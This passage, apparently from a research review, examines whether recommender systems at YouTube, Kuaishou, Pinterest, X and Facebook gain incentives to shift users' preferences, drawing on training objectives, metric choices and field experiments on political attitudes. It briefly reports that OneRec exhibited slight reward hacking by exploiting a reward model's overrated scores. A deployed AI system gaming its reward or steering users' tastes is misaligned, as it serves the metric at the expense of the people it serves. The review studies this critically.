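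Li and colleagues also describe earlier work on long-term rewards. SlateQ estimates the value of a whole page of recommendations as the sum of the values of its items, so the learner doesn't have to evaluate every possible page. Facebook released Horizon, its platform for applied reinforcement learning, as open source in 2018. In 2021, Minmin Chen and other colleagues followed the YouTube paper with work on using exploration to improve users' experience. Kuaishou's own 2023 work on retention is the closest to the value models that most platforms use. Its learner chose the weights on the predicted reactions to bring users back. Kuaishou added hand-designed rewards because return visits are rare and come late.

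### Planning within a session

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct live comparison between a recommender that optimizes for later saves and one that doesn't. The researchers work at Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images and videos, and tested two ways of ranking videos on 40 million users. The greedy version ranked each video by the probability that the user would save it. The other ranked by the sum of save probabilities over the rest of the session, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.75 per video. A save five videos later counts for 24% of a save now, and one ten videos later for 6%.

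| Change against the greedy version | In simulation | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |

In the live test, people watched 8.85% more videos but saved only 3.69% more, so saves per video watched fell by nearly 5%. A recommender that gives up some immediate reward to get more later would produce this pattern. But it could produce it just by keeping people in the app with videos that are pleasant to watch but not worth saving. The pattern therefore isn't evidence that anyone's tastes changed.

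The gains look much larger than Kuaishou's, but the greedy version was a weak baseline. Production rankers usually combine predictions of many reactions, and a ranker that uses only saves may under-recommend videos that people enjoy but don't save.

Ben Ayed and colleagues trained the planner on simulated users because experimenting on real users could have worsened their experience. They built the simulator from the existing model that predicts a user's next reaction. The planner shows a video, the model predicts the reaction, and both are added to the simulated user's recent history, which affects the next prediction. The rest of the user's profile stays fixed. Simulated users can therefore develop a taste during a session, but only through their most recent videos and reactions.

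This kind of simulator can also represent selection as influence. Suppose people who have just watched an angry political video often save the next one, but only because they already liked such videos. A model trained on the logs learns to predict a higher chance of saving an angry video when the user's history contains another. When the planner shows a simulated user an angry video, the predicted chance of saving the next one rises as if the video had changed the user. The planner could learn to steer people in a way that works only on simulated users. It could also miss a real influence that the logs don't reveal.

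### OneRec and its reward model

OneRec is the largest of these systems, and its reinforcement learning has the shortest time horizon. Its training objective, as described earlier, credits each video only with its own score from a reward model. Matveev and colleagues (2026) likewise wrote that OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, are trained to match a reward model rather than to optimise long-term reward. A reward model can give a system a long horizon if it forecasts long-term behaviour, as Spotify's podcast score does for the next two months of listening. OneRec's reward model, however, learns from immediate reactions such as clicks, likes and long views.

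Reinforcement learning also accounts for less of OneRec's success than its headline result suggests. In the week-long test in the *OneRec Technical Report*, the version trained with reinforcement learning raised time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.01%, too little to count as significant there. The gain reached 0.54% only when the reward model also picked the best of the generated videos to display. In a separate comparison, adding reinforcement learning with the combined score as its reward raised time spent in the app by 0.26%.

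In another experiment, OneRec's reward was the predicted probability that a user would view a video. When OneRec learned from candidates it had generated itself rather than those of an earlier, fixed version, the predicted probability rose by 5.6%, but time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The OneRec Team attributes the difference to slight reward hacking, meaning that OneRec found videos the reward model overrated. A learner can do this without influencing users.

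Kuaishou has since tried to make it harder for its recommender to exploit a faulty reward model by training on users' actual reactions. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), this raised time in the app by 0.299% and likes by 2.4%, compared with 0.269% and 6.6% when training with the reward model. Using real feedback doesn't lengthen the period the system optimizes over unless a video's reward includes what the user does afterwards.

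### Long-term rewards without reinforcement learning

Pinterest has also found a way to reward later behaviour with ordinary supervised training. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (July 2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues first looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting return to the app. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. People who saved items and explored a subject in depth were more likely to return in this way. Those who browsed lightly across many subjects were less likely to, once the researchers had allowed for how much people saw.

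These are correlations. Someone who has decided to redecorate her kitchen will explore kitchens in depth and come back next week, and the recommender need not have caused either. Pinterest nevertheless used the findings to define three rewards, which it tested on its home feed:

- Credit for later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same session, with less weight on more distant ones. Sessions that included a meaningful action rose by 0.36%, and weekly active users by 0.1%.
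- A penalty for items that people open and leave almost at once. The first version, with the same one-second limit for everyone, improved the feed's overall results, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less. After Pinterest shortened the limit for them, time in the app rose by 0.35% and the harm disappeared.
- Extra weight on items that a user engages with although they are unlike anything in her established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%.

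The credit for later saves is closely related to YouTube's estimator. The ranking model learns to predict how much engagement will follow an item, using logs in which the old recommender chose what people saw next. The prediction therefore estimates Q_β(s, a), the value of changing one recommendation and then following the old policy. Ranking by this estimate improves one choice at a time, and redeployment can build these choices into a plan, as with item B. Wang and colleagues chose supervised training because REINFORCE is often difficult to train and deploy, but supervised training doesn't remove the incentive.

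Pinterest adds predicted later engagement to its predictions of immediate reactions, and weights them so that overall immediate engagement stays about the same. The ranker can still select an item that gets fewer clicks now and more engagement later, but only if other recommendations make up for the loss.

The reward for new interests is unusual because it openly aims to broaden what people engage with. The recommender earns it when a user first responds to something unfamiliar, but earns nothing extra for further items on that subject once it has become an established interest. This reward therefore creates an incentive to keep introducing new subjects, but not to deepen the user's attachment to any of them.

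### Which systems have a revealed incentive

| System | Reward | Horizon | Stage | Live effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2019 (Chen and colleagues) | Several kinds of user activity | 4–10 hours | Candidate retrieval | +0.85% viewing time from the top-K correction |
| Kuaishou's user-author model (Li and colleagues) | Clicks, views, follows, gifts | Later interactions with the same author, possibly weeks away | Ranking | +0.131% watch time, +0.021% weekly retention |
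| RecoMind (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | Predicted saves | Rest of the session, γ = 0.75 | Ranking | +3.69% saves, +8.85% videos watched |
| OneRec | Reward model's score | The video itself | Retrieval and ranking in one model | +0.26% time in the main app from reinforcement learning |
| Pinterest's credit for later saves (Wang and colleagues) | Later saves, downloads, screenshots | Rest of the session | Ranking | +0.36% sessions with a meaningful action, +0.1% weekly active users |

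Training can reveal an incentive to change users only if it credits recommendations for what users do after they change, the data include such changes, and the state records enough information to recognise those changes.

Kuaishou's user-author model comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Its rewards can arrive weeks later, its state includes how much the user has watched the author before, and it explores by sometimes choosing an adjustment at random. Q-learning also credits earlier recommendations for later rewards, so the model can learn a multi-step strategy without relying on redeployment. This gives it an incentive to attach people to particular authors, which is much narrower than the incentive in Russell's argument.

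RecoMind meets the conditions within a session, for changes that its simulator can represent. Its discount factor is 0.75, well above the 0.52 at which item B becomes worth showing. The YouTube system and Pinterest's credit for later saves meet the conditions more weakly, because each round of training credits one changed recommendation at a time. Training gives none of the three an incentive to create a taste that raises reward only a month later. It would credit them for a taste that forms and raises reward within one evening, and that taste could last longer.

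OneRec doesn't meet the conditions, because no video gets credit for anything that happens after it. However, Kuaishou's A/B tests can still favour a version that shifts people's tastes.

Training therefore credits some recommenders in use for the later behaviour of users they have changed, as the third premise of Russell's argument requires. It is harder to tell whether these recommenders have learned a strategy of changing users. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it. A recommender could thus have a revealed incentive to change users but fail to find the strategy for years, while its engineers saw only a 0.1% rise in watch time.

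## What engineers tell the system to maximise

The engineers who built these systems chose what counted as a reward and how long after a recommendation a reward could still count. If a recommender has an incentive to change its users, one might therefore look for it in that objective rather than in the learning algorithm.

Engineers choose what a recommender maximises and how to train and test it. These choices give it an incentive to change users only if the measure it maximises rises when users change, and training or live tests credit earlier recommendations for the rise. The choice of measure alone doesn't determine whether the incentive exists, since a bandit and a long-horizon reinforcement learner can both maximise clicks.

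### How weights can carry a long-term aim

Imagine a value model that adds up two predictions, the chance that a viewer will like a video and the chance that she will follow its author. Both predictions come from myopic models. The like has a weight of 1, and the system can show her a one-off clip or the first episode of a series:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a follow | Score if a follow has weight 1 | Score if a follow has weight 10 |
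|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 10% | 0.2% | 0.102 | 0.12 |
| First episode | 6% | 1% | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The episode ranks first once the weight on a follow is above 5. Suppose the engineers test weights of 1 and 10 on live users and keep the one that leaves more of them active a month later. If 60% are still active with a weight of 1 and 61% with a weight of 10, they keep 10. The system's models predict only the viewer's immediate reaction, but the feed now gives up some likes to make people more likely to return.

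The engineers see the same 61% whether the extra percentage point is due to viewers who have come to like series or to viewers who always liked them and can now find them more easily.

The weight on follows is the same for every viewer, but raising it makes the most difference to viewers with a high predicted chance of following someone. It can therefore direct series towards the people most likely to become attached to them, even though nobody planned this for any individual.

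### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In a 2012 post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it had designed its suggestions "to drive views". That design rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned, such as those with suggestive thumbnails. YouTube changed Suggested Videos that March and its search in October, so that both favoured videos that kept people watching.

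The post gave several reasons for the change. Longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers, gave creators more engaged audiences, and created more opportunities for revenue. YouTube also had room to grow, since its viewers watched 4 billion hours a month while the average household watched several hours of television a day. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in the literature and in YouTube's own statements, that the change was meant to improve quality for users and that it was meant to increase revenue. These are compatible, but they differ on whose interests the new target mainly served.

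When YouTube changed its measure, it also made its suggestions favour videos that increased viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Some creators had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one. YouTube told them this wouldn't help, because it was optimising for a video's contribution to a longer session. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a simpler objective, the expected watch time of the video itself, under which a viewer who leaves after a minute contributes one minute.

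The simpler objective gives a video no credit for creating a taste, while the session objective can give it credit for what the viewer watches later that evening. The new measure would rise if people came to want longer videos, or more of them. A greater inclination to click on videos they soon abandoned would have raised only the old measure. The change therefore weakened the incentive to encourage that kind of clicking and strengthened the incentive to make people want to watch more.

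In its October announcement, YouTube also called the experimental results of the change to search positive because they showed "less clicking, more watching", which indicates that a fall in clicks did not count against a version that raised viewing time. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average time spent on each video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 minutes. It also said that total viewing had fallen, whereas YouTube said it had risen immediately. Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall from a drop in the number of views. With that much more time per video, total viewing would have fallen only if views had dropped by more than about 14%.

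YouTube claimed that watch time then grew by 50% a year, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Some of that growth presumably came from new users, so it doesn't measure how much existing users' tastes changed.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he was changing the goal of the company's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The Knight Institute essay, which draws partly on documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, describes Facebook's measure of these interactions as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

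These are immediate reactions, so a model can predict them without predicting users' later behaviour. The measure would still rise if users changed in ways that made them react more. For example, someone who comes to enjoy arguing with relatives about politics will write more comments, and each may draw replies from several other people. A count of comments doesn't distinguish a quarrel from a friendly conversation, although engineers could try to do so with further predictions and weights.

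An objective can also change a feed by changing what people write for it. The Knight Institute essay mentions research suggesting that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Readers then see angrier posts even if their own preferences and the recommender's formula stay the same. An outsider comparing feeds before and after a change of objective would have to separate this effect on authors from any effect on readers.

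### Asking users

Platforms have long been able to ask people what they think instead of inferring it from behaviour. Netflix originally recommended films that a user was likely to rate highly on a scale of one to five. Gamba and colleagues explain that behaviour produces far more data than ratings do and avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. It also records what people do, which may differ from what they would approve of.

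Surveys can supply some of the missing information, but few people answer them. Engineers can therefore train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said, then give that prediction a weight in the value model. YouTube has supplemented watch time with viewer surveys, likes and shares, according to *What Is YouTube Watch Time?*, a guide from Tubular Labs, which sells video analytics. Meta has worked for some time on using more direct feedback in its recommenders, according to WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*. The article is by researchers who worked with Meta employees on an experimental version of Facebook's feed, which would respond to volunteers' feedback over several months.

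Buttons such as "not interested" provide a simpler kind of feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* argues that the 2023 formula's high weight on negative feedback was good because it let people improve their feeds by rejecting posts, but that more explicit controls would be better.

Research on X shows how far engagement can diverge from what people say they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each user's algorithmic feed with their feed of followed accounts. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. This can happen even if nobody's values change, because an angry reply counts as engagement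 whether or not the user wants to see more.

The researchers also built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values its user has stated. This objective does not reward a recommender for changing those values, at least until the user states them again. The researchers acknowledge that it could produce feeds that only echo people's tastes.

### What X's code reveals about its objective

X's objective is the best one to read directly, because the company's August 2026 release contains the weights in use. Antipov reports weights of 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a private share and 20 for a copied link, compared with −31.2 for blocking an author and −58.8 for muting one. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model makes about sixty predictions. One is how long the viewer will look at the post. Each predicted second adds 0.004 to the post's score, so 125 seconds add as much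 as a like predicted with certainty.

The weights are a poor guide to what X values most, because they partly compensate for how rare some reactions are. X's developers say that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. A report's weight is −234, which is 468 times the size of a like's weight, so at average probabilities the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

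X's engineers also revise the weights. Since 2023 they have cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, or from 27 times the weight of a like to ten times. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) tested the new weights in a simulation of X. They hardly changed the order of posts (the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.995), and they didn't significantly change the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources.

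The same paper tried 2,083 other sets of weights, and about three-quarters of them widened the gap. The set that narrowed it most put all the weight on quote posts, which would have produced a very different feed. A new formula did better than any set of weights. It cut a post's score if the model predicted few replies and quotes, on the theory that these take more thought than a like or a repost. Changing a weight may have little effect when posts that do well on one reaction also do well on the others, so the form of the formula can matter more than the weights.

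People still set the weights in X's system and make exceptions, although X says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules. In July 2026 X announced a change to favour people who follow each other. Its head of product said that the reply section had felt like a "battleground" with strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. The August code includes what appears to be this change, a bonus of 15 that raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual followers. The system multiplies the bonus by the chance that the viewer will reply, so the bonus mainly promotes mutual followers whom the viewer is likely to answer.

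A user who comes to enjoy arguing will reply more often, and posts that she is likely to argue with will then score higher. The formula doesn't credit the earlier posts that led her to enjoy arguing, but the weights may do so indirectly, depending on how X chose them. If its engineers kept the weights that brought the most people back after a month, the formula has a long-term aim, as in the invented example of clips and series, but it may not if they chose the weights to make replies friendlier. We can't tell from the weights alone how they were chosen.

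Published code gives limited evidence about incentives. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X published in 2025. They traced each decision in the finished feed back to its source and found 13 places where live code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The parts that filtered and ranked posts were among the hardest to inspect. Earlier releases were even less informative. Bekavac and Mayer also note that outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

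The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, and regulators can demand that the largest platforms explain the design and logic of theirs. To learn whether a company favours versions of its recommender that change users, a regulator would also need to ask which results the company uses to decide whether to launch a new version, and how long after changing the recommender it measures them.

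### Do longer measures restrain manipulation?

Some critics want platforms to optimise for long-term value to users instead of engagement, according to the WIRED article. In practice, the available measures are usually retention and satisfaction. The argument for them is that people stop using services they regret, so manipulating users will hurt a company's results if it measures for long enough. YouTube's experience supports this when users regret a choice quickly, since a misleading thumbnail gets a click but little watch time. Pinterest also found only through longer measurement that one of its changes was making less active users return less often.

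The opposing argument is that a metric that covers a longer period also rewards lasting changes in what people want, such as a taste that takes a month to form.

The two arguments conflict when a viewer comes to want more of what she once regretted. In an invented example, a feed adds late-night gambling streams. Without the streams, people watch 5 hours a week, 1% leave each week, and 70% say in a survey that their time was well spent. With the streams, people watch 6 hours a week for the first four weeks, but 4% leave each week and only 40% say their time was well spent. Those who stay acquire a taste for the streams, and from the fifth week on they watch 8 hours a week, 0.5% leave each week, and 80% say their time was well spent. The last column shows the results if nobody acquired the taste and the pattern of the first four weeks continued.

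| Measure | Ordinary feed | Streams, tastes change | Streams, tastes stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours watched in the first 4 weeks, per starting user | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Still using the service after 4 weeks | 96% | 85% | 85% |
| Still using it after 12 weeks | 89% | 82% | 61% |
| Still using it after a year | 59% | 67% | 12% |
| Satisfied in week 4 | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Satisfied in week 12, among those who remain | 70% | 80% | 40% |

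Watch time is higher with the streams from the first week. Retention is higher with the ordinary feed for about half a year, so maximising retention does restrain the system here, and for longer than most A/B tests last. After 29 weeks, the feed with the streams has kept more people, but only because it changed what they want. If they had continued to regret watching, nearly nine in ten would have left by the end of the year.

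The claim that people leave what they regret is therefore true in this example, but it assumes that the regret lasts. A company that maximises retention over a year gains by ending the regret, either by removing the streams or by making people want them.

The result also depends on how strongly regret drives people away. Many people regret an evening's viewing and open the app again the next day. Gamba and colleagues call it an open question whether watch time promotes videos that are engaging but that people don't value in retrospect. If the streams drove away 1.2% of users a week in the first month instead of 4%, the feed with the streams would retain more users after six weeks.

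Satisfaction surveys begin to reward creating the taste sooner than retention does, because people who have acquired it report that they are content, and those who left in regret no longer answer. How much this matters depends on where the company uses the answers. A myopic value model that predicts each viewer's satisfaction would rank the streams low for a newcomer, because it would predict that she would regret them. It would rank them high only for someone who already wanted them, so it gives the system no incentive to create the taste. If the company instead used the week-12 survey to decide which version to launch, it would choose the version that had created the taste. The "not interested" button has a similar weakness, since people stop pressing it once they no longer mind what they see.

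None of these measures can distinguish the gambling streams from piano lessons. A beginner at the piano may dread practising for a month, feel tempted to give up, and then come to love it. The hours spent, departures and survey answers may be the same in both cases. To treat the two differently, a company would have to ask people beforehand how they want to change, as Carroll and colleagues suggested.

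## Field evidence on whether recommendations change what users want

A company's metrics don't show whether its users' preferences have changed, so researchers have looked for such changes using experiments on users and public records of what people rated. They have measured what people consume, what they believe about particular items, what attitudes they hold, and what they choose later when everyone has the same options. The last of these comes closest to testing for a preference shift as defined here, and researchers have measured it least often.

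Most of this work bears on Russell's two premises about people: that recommendations can shift preferences, and that users whose preferences have shifted yield more reward.

### What people consume

Someone may watch a recommended film only because the recommendation reminded them that it exists. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated this effect from others in an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. They studied 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them into trios with similar predictions. They then randomly assigned the films in each trio so that one could be recommended, one could appear only in a survey, and one would appear in neither. In the survey, users saw a film's title and poster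 and, if they hadn't seen the film, said how much they expected to like it.

In the trios that the recommendations or the survey reached, users watched 1.2% of the films that the site neither asked about nor recommended, 1.4% of those it could only ask about, and 3.2% of those it could recommend. Recommending a film therefore more than doubled the chance that users would watch it, even compared with only asking about it. The survey's effect is less certain. If we count every film that users rated during the study, the survey adds 1.1 percentage points and a recommendation adds another 1.3. But the survey may have prompted users to rate films they had seen years before, so this count probably overstates the survey's effect on viewing.

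The experiment shows that recommendations change behaviour, but not that they change preferences, since a user may have watched a film she would have liked just as much a year earlier. The same difficulty arises on shopping sites, where recommendations can help shoppers without changing what they want. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) lists three ways they can help: showing shoppers products they value highly, making the site easier to navigate, and giving more information.

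Studies of political content have often measured what the recommender shows users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a long-running experiment in which Twitter kept a random group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a feed without personalised ranking. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. This result concerns what appeared in users' feeds, so it does not establish whether what they wanted changed.

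Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested whether YouTube's recommendations were more partisan than what people watched anyway. They used the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 from a group that watched a lot of far-right news and 32 from a centrist group. For each person, four bots watched the first 60 videos in the history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three picked videos from the sidebar or the home page by a fixed rule.

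On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that followed the real person. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of far-right videos. In another test, bots switched from far-right videos to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the home page.

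This is evidence against the idea that YouTube led partisan viewers to increasingly extreme videos, at least after it changed its algorithm in 2019. But bots have no preferences for recommendations to change, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues treated each person's later history as a record of their own preferences, which years of earlier recommendations may have helped to form. A moderate feed doesn't rule out steering either, because in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation the recommender polarised users by showing them posts from the opposing side.

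### What people believe about an item

Aridor and colleagues also asked MovieLens users about the same films before and after the site had recommended them. On average, a recommendation changed neither how sure users were about a film nor how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. The study found an effect only among users who had been unsure. Its estimates imply that, for the least certain users, a recommendation reduced uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the prediction.

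Those changes look too small to explain the extra viewing. In the same data, a one-star higher expected rating goes with about a one-percentage-point higher chance of watching. Even for the least certain users, the measured changes in belief would account for only about 0.1 of the 1.8 percentage points that a recommendation added. Part of the gap may arise because the survey asked about expectations only for films people hadn't seen. It would have missed the people whose beliefs changed the most if they watched the film before the next survey.

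Recommendations did lead users to look for information. They raised the share of films whose details page a user visited by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, while the survey alone had no such effect. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the paper, concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users. If this is right, much of a recommender's effect on users' choices comes from informing them rather than changing their preferences.

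Predictions also affect the ratings people give after consuming an item, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Adomavicius and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments on it for *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In two of them, people watched television programmes and gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

The viewers may not have enjoyed the programmes more. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias, although no design removed it. They also found that the bias arises partly because the prediction and the viewer's answer use compatible scales. Someone who has just seen "4.5" and has to pick a number may settle near 4.5 whatever she felt about the programme. To that extent, the prediction changed her answer without changing her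 taste. The experiments on television programmes asked for ratings straight away, so they can't show whether a real change in enjoyment would last until the viewer's next choice.

Anchoring is relevant to the premise about reward. If engineers judge a system by how well it predicts ratings, it scores better when users' ratings move towards its predictions, whether or not their enjoyment has changed.

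### Political attitudes

Russell's examples concern political views, which are harder to change than an expectation about a film. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Across three experiments, 7,851 people watched up to five videos each in a single session. After each video, some people could choose from three videos with its political slant and one with the opposite slant, while others could choose from two of each. Everyone answered questions about the policy roughly a week before the session and immediately after it.

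The slanted menus changed what people watched. Liberals with slanted menus chose liberal videos 5 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced menus, and conservatives chose liberal videos 13 points less often. If people had picked at random, the menus alone would have produced a difference of about 12 points.

Attitudes to the policies barely changed. On an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted menus had a statistically reliable effect on only two groups, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 towards the conservative end, and moderates whose first video was conservative moved 0.05. The menus did not adapt to the individual, so the experiments tested the effect of slanted options, not of a system that can learn whom it can persuade.

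An effect too small for such an experiment to detect could still matter if it accumulated. Suppose that an evening on a slanted feed moves a viewer by 0.001 on the index, and that a share r of any shift survives until the next day. After n evenings, the total shift is

0.001 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If 90% of the shift survives each day, the total levels off at 0.01, which would still be hard to detect. If 99% survives, the total reaches about 0.06 after three months and 0.1 after a year. A one-session experiment can't distinguish these cases, because they differ only in how fast the shift fades. Liu and colleagues surveyed people again about a week later in two of their experiments, but didn't analyse the answers because they had found no substantial effect immediately after the session.

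Longer experiments can rule out more possible effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known one, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The political content of their feeds changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, although people saw a lot of content from like-minded sources.

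If the algorithm had shifted these people's attitudes before the experiment, and the shift faded by 1% a day once they were on the chronological feed, about 60% of it would have gone by the end of the three months. The null result is therefore evidence against a large shift that fades at that rate. It is much weaker evidence against a permanent shift, because that would remain after the algorithm was turned off.

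### Turning the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could test for such an asymmetry because X let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table gives the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with staying on the original feed.

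| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Neither change detectably affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

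This is the strongest evidence so far that a feed algorithm in commercial use can change political attitudes, but it rests on the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, a small part of the sample. With that many people, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations but would usually have missed one half that size. Studies near the limit of what they can detect tend to overestimate the effects they find, so the true effect may be smaller.

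The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, since the algorithmic feed was the default. They were slightly older on average and more likely to have a college education. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but acknowledge that people who want more control over their feed might also react to it differently.

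They attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative political activists, and some people followed them. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the activists' posts would keep appearing after someone turned the algorithm off. The chronological feeds available to people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

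The explanation is plausible, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't observe it over time. They would have needed to switch the algorithm on for a group of people, switch it off again and survey the group later. If they are right, part of the lasting effect depends on the accounts people follow and could disappear if they unfollowed them. Some of the change in attitudes may also come from new information, true or false, about Trump or the war in Ukraine. The survey can't distinguish the effect of new information from a change in what people would want given the same information.

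Experiments in which people stop using a platform entirely also fit the explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. Deactivation removes both the algorithm and the accounts people follow, but it also removes everything else they do on Facebook.

Some effects of a feed fade quickly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes two experiments on X that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts lowered the anger people reported while using the feed by about 5 points, and seeing more raised it by about the same amount. Sadness changed in the same way. After the experiment, neither emotion differed significantly between the groups. The re-ranking also affected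 how people felt about the other party, whereas Gauthier and colleagues detected no such effect from X's own algorithm.

### From an effect to an incentive

Even a large and permanent effect on attitudes would not show that X's algorithm had an incentive to cause it. In 2023 the average post in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds. A myopic ranker that favours posts likely to get a reaction would also fill a feed with popular posts. If posts by conservative activists get many reactions, the ranker would show more of them, and any change in readers' views would be a side effect.

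The company's own choices could have the same result. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. To find an incentive to change users, researchers would have to apply the counterfactual test described earlier, which removes the credit the system gets for changing them. An experiment that compares two feeds can't detect that incentive, because it varies what people see but not how the system is trained.

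The same limit applies to studies that find no effect. A recommender might have an incentive to change people's politics but be bad at it, or it might be changing something that no survey measured, such as a taste for longer videos.

### Why effects on consumption are easier to find

Nearly all these studies find a clear effect on what people see or watch, and little or no effect on what they think. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which had people use the algorithmic and chronological timelines on X for a week, also found a gap between behaviour and perception, and suggests that attitudes change less easily than the content of a feed. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges made people's news viewing more balanced but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

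Part of the difference between the effects on viewing and on attitudes is that people mostly choose from what is in front of them, so slanted recommendations produce slanted viewing even if people choose at random. A change in attitude requires a change in the person, whose attitudes are also shaped by family, work, television and everything they believed before the experiment began.

Consumption is also easier to measure than attitudes. Each MovieLens user provided data on hundreds of films, whereas a survey usually gets one answer per person to each question. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is about 1,100 people per group for an effect of 0.12, and nearly 18,000 for an effect of 0.03, which is more than most academics can recruit. A large platform's recommender has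 far more data, so it could respond to a shift that outside researchers can't detect, if the shift affects clicks.

### Later choices from the same options

A direct test for preference shifts would give two groups different recommenders for some time, then give both the same one and compare what they choose. Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) used this kind of design at Google to study advertisements. They showed groups of users different advertisements for a period, then gave everyone the same treatment and measured the remaining difference in how often people clicked, which showed how users had learned to click less or more.

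Because both groups were now shown the same advertisements, the remaining difference must have come from the users, but their preferences need not have changed. People who have seen many useless advertisements learn to expect more of them and stop looking, though they may still want the same products. The experiments show that earlier content can change later clicking, and that a company can measure this change and therefore select for it.

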